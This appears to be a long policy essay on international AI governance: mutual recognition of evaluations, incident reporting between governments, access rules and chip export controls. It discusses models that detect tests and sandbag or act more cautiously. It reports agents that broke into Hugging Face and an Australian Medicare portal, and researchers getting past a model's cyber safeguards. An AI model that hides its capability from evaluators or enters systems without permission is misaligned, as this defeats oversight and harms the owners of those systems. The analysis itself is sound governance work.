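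Testing a model with its safeguards off is better for assessing the risk from theft, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could do.

A completely fixed procedure would soon underestimate new models, much as a fixed compute number does. Evaluators could test every model on a common harness, then seek the best result they can get with any other harness, including the developer's own. The threshold would apply to the higher score. Astra's two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, so running the test twice is affordable, at least for a test like this one.

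Astra's results also count against relying on training compute alone. Its training compute was the same in every test, but its score with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, and the adapter raised the score further.

### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results, saves each government from repeating every test on every model. Governments have long used it for the security of IT products through an arrangement based on a standard called the Common Criteria.

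Under the Common Criteria arrangement, an independent licensed laboratory examines a product, and a national body called a certificate-authorising scheme issues a certificate if the results justify it. All the signatories then recognise the certificate, according to the Common Criteria website. There were 18 authorising schemes in March 2023, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Other members, called "consuming" members, accept certificates but don't issue them. Austria is one, and New Zealand became one in 2022 after years of running a joint scheme with Australia. A small country can therefore benefit from the testing without paying for its own certification body.

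Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other CCRA members check its competence through a "shadow certification". Under the CCRA Management Committee's *Operating Procedures* (2004), the team studies the national scheme's documents, then visits for two weeks and reviews at least two of its evaluations. Periodic assessments continue after the scheme is admitted.

A member may still decline to recognise a certificate in a particular case because of national law or an official obligation. The arrangement also recognises checks only up to a set level, and *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, notes that a certificate can include checks above that level. A certificate does not guarantee that a product is secure, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns buyers that certification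 is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

An AI agreement could copy most of this. Experts from several institutes could watch a new institute carry out two evaluations before the others accepted its results. This would be useful because, in the joint tests of 2024, the institutes found the differences in their GSM8K results only by looking at each other's work. Licensed laboratories could do much of the testing. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a model had crossed a threshold.

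Mutual recognition of test results would probably need a limit as well. Governments might accept each other's results on routine tests but insist on repeating those that cover biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. This would reduce the savings on the most expensive tests, but a government that could not check the most alarming results for itself might refuse to join.

AI certificates would go out of date faster than those for ordinary IT products. A new harness can change what a model can do even if its weights stay the same, as Astra shows. A certificate would therefore have to name the model version and test conditions, and expire when either changed significantly. Certification would also depend on some agreement about methods, but the US standards agency NIST wrote in early 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

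### When a model notices the test

The main objection to shared evaluations and capability thresholds is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It might act more cautiously than it would with a real user, or do worse on a dangerous task than it could. NAAIMES accepts that behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but a model that doesn't write this may still suspect one. NAAIMES considers how to measure this unspoken awareness an open research question.

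Better cooperation between institutes does not solve this problem, because ten institutes could run the same test on the same model, get identical scores, and all be wrong for the same reason.

One response is to make tests more realistic. The organisers of the 2025 agent exercise recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly because these might make a model less likely to detect that it is in a simulation. This seems worth doing, but models may still detect the simulation, especially as they get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

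Evaluators can also read the transcripts, or search them with software, for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any such signs with the score and discuss how they might have affected it. That would warn other governments not to rely on a doubtful result, although transcripts reveal only the suspicions a model puts into words.

Evaluators can also test a model after release, when they can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour with real users. Participants in the survey supported evaluations at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a developer releases a new version (1.30). But by then, any harmful behaviour the model had concealed before release could already cause harm.

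The objection is much stronger against low scores than high ones. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the situation. Evaluators have to rule out cheating, since models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring, but they can usually use the logs to help with that. A model that fails to break in may lack the ability or may have held back.

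An agreement should impose duties on models that score high on dangerous-capability evaluations, but it should not exempt a model from all duties because it scores low. For example, every model above a compute threshold could need basic security and monitoring, however harmless it appeared in tests. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it does not depend on how a model behaves during an evaluation.

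## Incident reporting between governments

Tests will miss some dangerous behaviour. When something goes wrong, other governments need to hear about it soon enough to fix the same weakness at home and to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The Paris Call supports early warning systems for this purpose, but no treaty yet requires one government to warn another about a frontier model.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

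Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has been inside a hospital's network in another country. If the rule were only to "report serious incidents promptly", the developer wouldn't know whether this incident counts or whom to call.

The definition of an incident determines which events developers must report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that read private files and hurt nobody would probably fall outside that category. An agreement could instead require reports of specific events, such as an agent entering a system without permission or someone copying a model's weights, whether or not they cause harm. Developers can often confirm such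 events long before anyone knows the full harm. However, officials would get many more reports, most of them about minor incidents.

Another problem is that developers have the information, so a government can only pass on what its own companies tell it. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Some states have such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The White House accord sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require companies to notify regulators.

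China's government has more power over its companies, but Delo describes its oversight as split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Both governments could therefore promise each other prompt warnings and still learn of an incident from news reports.

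The rule must also specify who receives the report. Reporting only to the affected government limits who sees sensitive details, but reporting to a central body lets other countries check for the same flaw. The first message can cover only what the agent did and when, whether it is still running, and whom to contact. An explanation of the cause can follow.

Finally, the rule should protect whoever reports an incident. Otherwise, a company that expects a lawsuit or a government that expects sanctions has a reason to delay reporting in case nobody notices.

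### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments have already written binding rules of this kind for two other dangers that cross borders.

| | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005 version) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | An event that meets at least two of four criteria: serious impact, unusual or unexpected, risk of international spread, risk of travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count |
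| Who reports | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs, through an office that is always on call |
| To whom | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| What it shares | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause and likely spread | Laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and measures taken |
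| Protection | The state may give information in confidence | WHO cannot generally circulate a notification until conditions such as confirmed international spread are met |

The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. This is encouraging for an AI agreement because it shows rivals can agree on notification quickly after a bad enough accident.

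However, the convention relies on the responsible state to admit an accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is also voluntary under the convention, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so. An AI agreement would face the same pressure to exempt military systems.

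The health regulations are less strict than their 24-hour deadline suggests, because the 24 hours begin only after the government has assessed the event. National authorities have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a government can comply and still notify WHO three days after receiving it. Notification can take much longer if nobody recognises the disease. The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea notified WHO about three months later, in March 2014, within days of a laboratory identifying the virus.

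China was more clearly late in sharing information about COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about a pneumonia cluster on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The regulations include no penalty for missing the deadline.

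Still, the regulations helped WHO to ask states for information. WHO may act on reports from journalists, doctors or other governments, and the state concerned then has to respond. An AI agreement should include the same power, because the victim of a break-in may report it before the developer does.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a rule on incident reporting between governments for frontier AI is a bilateral channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026. The two governments had agreed to hold a formal AI dialogue in May, during President Trump's state visit to China, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Bessent* (2026),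 an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out export controls on chips. This omission probably made the proposal easier for both sides to accept.

Trump and Xi Jinping approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. The two governments published similar accounts on 26 September. China's foreign ministry described a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese statement, which used "AI", was one page long, and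 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it "light on details".

More seriously, both statements left important questions open. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff the channel on each side.

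A reporting channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow avoided part of this problem by exchanging test messages every hour, so each side at least knew that someone was there.

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, however, VOA cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operational and that the governments were still relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can work when the officials know each other and the problem is obvious, but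 it is poorly suited to a technical warning that arrives in the middle of the night.

The channel also suits an American government that wants no international authority over AI, because it needs no new institution. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. But a channel between two governments does not cover third countries, so it would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the agent in its Medicare portal.

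In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and accusations of AI theft. Incident warnings seem to be one such area, since both governments benefit from knowing that a strange intrusion was an accident. George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks other countries may follow the US-China precedent.

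### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but the most specific result was about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

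The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This could apply to commercial chatbots as well as missiles, whereas Bessent's version applies only to major military operations.

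Neither version is a written commitment. No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how they would monitor it and still have to decide which operations count as major. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding is broader, but what would violate it is less clear.

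Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters. The guardrails therefore have no known content, and public accounts of the meeting gave no opening date for the incident channel.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Shenzhen outcome gives little reason to disagree, but a working incident channel would not need such a treaty.

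### Two incidents, two clocks

The incidents of 2026 show why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents on 20 July. In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September.

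Suppose an agreement had required developers to give notice within 24 hours:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| Notice due if the clock starts at the event | 12 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learns of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Notice due if the clock starts at that discovery | 21 July | Between 2 August and 1 September |
| First known disclosure | 16 July, by the victim | 10 September, by OpenAI |

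If the reporting deadline had been counted from the event, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack before it ended and eight days before the company knew its agents were responsible. For the Medicare portal, the deadline would have passed at least six weeks before OpenAI found out. Such a rule would mostly punish companies for not knowing about an incident. It would give developers a strong reason to watch their agents closely, but they might also send warnings about anything unusual to protect themselves.

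A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, and OpenAI would still have missed it in the Medicare case by at least nine days. But Australia would have received its warning only 9 to 39 days sooner, out of a total delay of 84 days. Most of the remaining delay came from OpenAI not noticing the incident, which the rule would have excused. The rule could even reward developers for not reading their logs, because the deadline would not start to run until they discovered an incident.

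The best solution is probably to count the reporting deadline from discovery and also require developers to look for incidents. For example, if developers had to review the logs of every agent test within seven days, a competent review would have found the Medicare access by 25 June, and Australia would have heard by 26 June. This depends on the logs recording what the agent did, so an agreement would need a minimum standard for record-keeping. It could also treat a developer as aware of anything its own records plainly showed.

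The Hugging Face attack also suggests that victims should be able to start the process. Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by 16 July, so if victims had to report within 24 hours, governments would have had a notice by 17 July, four days before the deadline for OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have named the attacker in that notice, but governments could have begun asking developers whether any of their tests were out of control.

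Reports that pass through governments take longer. If OpenAI had 24 hours to tell Washington and Washington had another 24 hours to tell Canberra, the deadline for the Medicare notice would move from 1 to 2 September. The extra day is worth accepting because the other government's security services will take a government's warning seriously. In an emergency, though, the developer should also contact the victim directly.

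It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was an international incident, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States. Under a definition like the nuclear convention's, the US government might have argued that the attack had no significant effect abroad. Under criteria like those for disease, the attack would very likely have counted, because it was unusual and the damage could spread through a company that hosts models for users around the world.

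The delays would be more dangerous between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". In July, OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had to decide how to respond without knowing who was responsible. An early message that American officials were checking their developers' tests would have helped, even before they had an answer.

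### Secrets and retaliation

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep incidents secret. A detailed report of how an agent escaped could help someone else release one, and could reveal what an unreleased model can do. It might also expose a weakness in the victim's network before anyone has fixed it.

A government that reports an incident also risks retaliation. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the bans punished it for its skill in detecting the variant. Under the health regulations, such restrictions should be based on scientific evidence, but this didn't prevent the bans.

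Beijing could expect something similar. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad. A Chinese report that one of its models had escaped human control would strengthen the case for more restrictions.

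The United States would worry instead that Beijing might not believe its warning, because an intelligence service caught inside a foreign network could blame a runaway agent. If a few false stories like this came through the channel, honest warnings would lose their value too. A government could make its warning more credible by sharing some of the agent's logs, but these are among the records it would least want a rival to see.

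Confidentiality reduces these risks but does not remove them. An agreement could keep the first report between the two governments and limit it to what the recipient needs to protect itself. The report would not need to include model weights, training methods or the full technique behind an escape. Aviation offers a model for protecting the people involved. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time.

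If a report stays confidential, other countries with the same weakness don't hear about it. A company might also use a secret report to bury an embarrassing failure. An agreement could address both problems by limiting how long reports stay secret. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and governments could likewise share a summary with all parties once the immediate danger has passed. They would need a faster way to warn each other about flaws that attackers were already using.

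Staying silent is also risky when an incident has a victim, because a developer that says nothing may look guilty when the victim finds out. Hugging Face went public four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The case for confidential reporting is therefore strongest for incidents that outsiders may never see, such as the theft of weights or an escape that a developer stops just in time. But a government that fears the consequences can choose not to report these incidents, so the other side would need a way to detect the omission.

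## Rules on who may use models and advanced chips

Access rules are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. An agreement would have to cover three kinds of access: customers' use of powerful models, evaluators' access to models and records, and countries' ability to get the chips that train and run the models. These need separate rules because a hospital in Kenya, for example, might need a model's help to find security flaws in its network without needing the model's weights or a data centre full of advanced chips. So far, the United States has mostly acted alone, using export controls, which are laws on what may be sold or sent to foreigners.

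### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law can treat giving a foreigner access within the country as an export. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

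Checking nationality would have been hard even with more time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. A developer might know which company is paying but not whose request the software is passing on.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is right, foreigners could still get from China what the order kept from them.

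Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. The controls were meant to prevent cyberattacks, but while in force they also took a tool away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension frustrated customers in the cybersecurity industry.

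### What a shared standard would have to specify

A standard would first have to specify what developers check about their customers. Nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the June order excluded a security engineer at a Danish hospital but would have allowed an American criminal. Checking who customers are, whom they work for and what they want the model for would be more useful. Developers would need these checks in place before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, so that a government could later block particular users without blocking everyone. However, developers would hold more personal data, and some legitimate users would struggle to prove who they are.

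The standard would also need a procedure for review. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process in law, based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for judging how serious a "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards, is. Its current proposal asks:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
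- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. But companies that lose money when a model is suspended shouldn't do the scoring alone. AI security institutes could do it instead, and an emergency suspension could lapse after a few days unless they confirmed the danger.

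Allies would need notice of a suspension because their companies and public services may depend on an American model. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order, as Anthropic described it, had no exception for the institute's staff. A government may have good reason to act within hours, but it could tell its partners at the same time what it had suspended and when it would review the decision, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

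### Programmes for trusted defenders

A model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders, so OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders more capability than the public gets. Individuals and companies that verify their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme can use OpenAI's models for security work they would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives partner organisations a separate version of the model, Mythos 5. An independent researcher therefore has a clearer route into OpenAI's programme, while Anthropic has fewer users to monitor.

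The US government also helps decide who gets Mythos 5. On 26 June, it approved renewed access for a set of American organisations. When it lifted the general controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. A bank in Singapore, for example, might pass all of Anthropic's checks and still have to wait for US government approval.

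If developers vet users by different criteria, someone whom one developer rejects can apply to another. An agreement could set minimum rules on identity checks, permitted uses, record-keeping and when a developer must remove a user. It could also let developers accept each other's checks, so that defenders would only need to pass them once. However, a mistaken approval could then give an attacker access to every participating developer's most capable model, and a mistaken refusal could shut an honest researcher out of all of them. Shared vetting would therefore need a quick way to revoke access and a right of appeal.

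### What evaluators may see

Evaluators need to see things that even trusted customers don't, such as unreleased models and the details of their safeguards. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the details of those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for their tests. Anthropic made these promises voluntarily and to the US government, so they give foreign institutes no right to the same access or support.

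Belfield writes that independent tests might even require access to the weights. Sending the weights to several national institutes would create more places where they could be stolen. Foreign evaluators could instead work at the developer's site, or through a connection that lets them run tests without copying the model. An agreement should also exempt accredited evaluators from nationality bans, or a government could end foreign testing of a model by calling it a security risk.

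Evaluators would also need records of how people had used the model. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If no other copy exists, an evaluator who asks about an attack six weeks later may find no records, so an agreement would have to set a minimum retention period. A longer period would help investigators but expose more of customers' private work.

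### The nuclear bargain and its version for chips

The best-known international agreement on access to a technology is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Suppliers may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

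Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same supply rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and his proposed International AI Agency would take the IAEA's role.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled supply | Nuclear material and equipment | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips |
| What an importer must accept | IAEA safeguards | The AI agency's safeguards and chip tracking |
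| What it gets | Peaceful nuclear technology | Chips for frontier AI |
| What the leading powers accept | They keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament | The same safeguards as other members |

Belfield would build the agreement on existing export controls in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
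2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips. If some go missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for them, and random audits check the registry.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. For example, a chip could slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed approval, or a large training run could need approval from several parties before it started.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the AI agency, but can resume sales if a country comes into compliance.

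The controls would not affect ordinary electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered. Belfield also argues that countries can't get around the controls by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years and developers have to keep buying new ones. The threat of losing access is therefore stronger for chips than for uranium, which does not go out of date.

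Nuclear history also shows how trading technology for a promise of peaceful use can fail. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips are even easier to divert, because the same ones can train either a medical model or a hacking model. An importer's promise would therefore have to cover how it uses the chips throughout their useful life.

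Belfield accepts that countries might resent the agreement, as many resent the divide between nuclear powers and everyone else. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier AI rules when he wrote in 2024. He answers the objection about China by saying that existing controls already shut it out, and that his agreement would at least offer a way back in. But he also expects the AI agency to consist of American allies without China, so that offer wouldn't be worth much.

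The United States tried something similar on its own with a rule it published in January 2025 but never enforced. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would have given countries and companies that accepted security measures access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips.

### The chip rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department formally withdrew the 2025 rule on 16 November 2026, when it released a new one aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Earlier controls stopped these companies from buying the best American chips, but not from using the same chips through a data centre in Malaysia. The new rule took effect on 19 November.

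The United States requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for smuggling to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. About 40 countries were already under similar controls, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

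Another part applies worldwide and requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it knows, or should know, that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. At half their peak speed, these would take about ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for smaller projects, but a frontier training run would take far too long.

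The rule depends on identity checks, as the June order did. Suppliers must find out from the data centre who owns its customers, and if the data centre refuses to tell them, the government presumes the supplier knew about the Chinese users. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Company ownership is easier to check than the nationality of millions of users. The 90-day deadline is also much more realistic than the few hours Anthropic had. But Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

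China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" on 17 November and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries. When Trump and Xi met two days later, China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

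The rule also named Singapore as a smuggling risk, one day after the country joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration against technology smuggling. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government defended Singapore's reputation and asked American officials for details.

The new rule rewards good security less than the 2025 rule did. Holland & Knight notes that the new rule removed a scheme that pre-approved foreign data centres if they met high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. Licensing officials will consider how well each of the five countries enforces export controls, which gives their governments a reason to improve enforcement. But the general exemption requires an American headquarters, so a Malaysian company can't qualify by improving its security.

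### Leverage and home-grown chips

Chip controls give the United States bargaining power because China still depends on foreign computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If enforcement works, the United States could restrict almost 40% of the expected supply and offer to restore some of it in a deal.

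The controls influence third countries. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Malaysian government had told its data centres to follow the new rule, which an American agency wrote. Malaysia complied quickly even though it had hoped to build an industry partly on Chinese customers.

But China has leverage too, because American manufacturers need its rare earths, and the truce under which it keeps exporting them expires on 10 January 2027. Companies in other countries could also face conflicting demands from the two governments. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China warned in 2025 that companies following American restrictions on Huawei chips might break its law against foreign sanctions. If China responds to these rules in the same way, a data centre in Singapore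 might be unable to obey both countries' laws.

The strongest argument against the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire, though the company also wanted the sales. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the announcement, shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those in SMIC, China's main chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

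This has a nuclear precedent as well. In 1946, the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped it build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear technology again. Exclusion delayed Britain but also gave it a reason to build an independent programme. By the time the United States offered access again, it could no longer ask Britain to give up the bomb in exchange.

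Advanced chips are harder to make than a first atomic bomb, at least for a country that needs millions of them. Belfield thought in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. Export controls probably slow China down for now, but they also give it a reason to rely less on American chips, so they are most useful in negotiations that happen soon.

The US government has not said what China could do on AI safety to get better chips. In January 2026, it began considering sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China case by case. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments to half of what American customers receive, and require buyers to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely. In November, Trump suggested that China might get the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China can get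 them just by waiting, it has little reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange.

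## Checking that parties comply

A deal that gave China better chips in exchange for limits on its AI would need a way for the United States to check that China kept to those limits. China would want to check American companies in return.

### What inspectors need to see

Inspectors need different evidence for each duty. For an access rule, they need to know where the advanced chips are and who is using them. For a security standard, they need to examine the buildings, networks and staff checks that protect a model's weights. For an evaluation standard, they need proof that the model the company runs is the same one that was tested. Incident reporting is probably the hardest duty to check, because inspectors have to find incidents that nobody reported. They would need the developer's own logs or an employee willing to talk.

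Secret training runs, stolen weights and weak security are hard to detect for different reasons. A large training run leaves physical traces, but a government can split it across several small sites, and the computations in training look much like those in ordinary use. A theft of weights leaves fewer traces, because the owner still has the weights afterwards and the thief can run the copy on relatively few chips. Weak security is easier to detect on site, but a developer has good reason to keep foreign inspectors out, since a list of its weaknesses would be very useful to a spy.

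### The main mechanisms

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and that political support for an agreement would be very strong, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

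They rated a mechanism's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" if it needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times in the table are their estimates of how long each mechanism would take to design and introduce. They had low confidence in most of these estimates.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it detects | How it could fail | Readiness |
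|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owners report where their chips are and every sale | Differences between the record and what inspectors find | Owners leave chips out | High, under 1 year |
| Data-centre inspections | Access to count chips and check their identities | Missing or swapped chips | Chips move between visits, or have forged identities | High, under 1 year |
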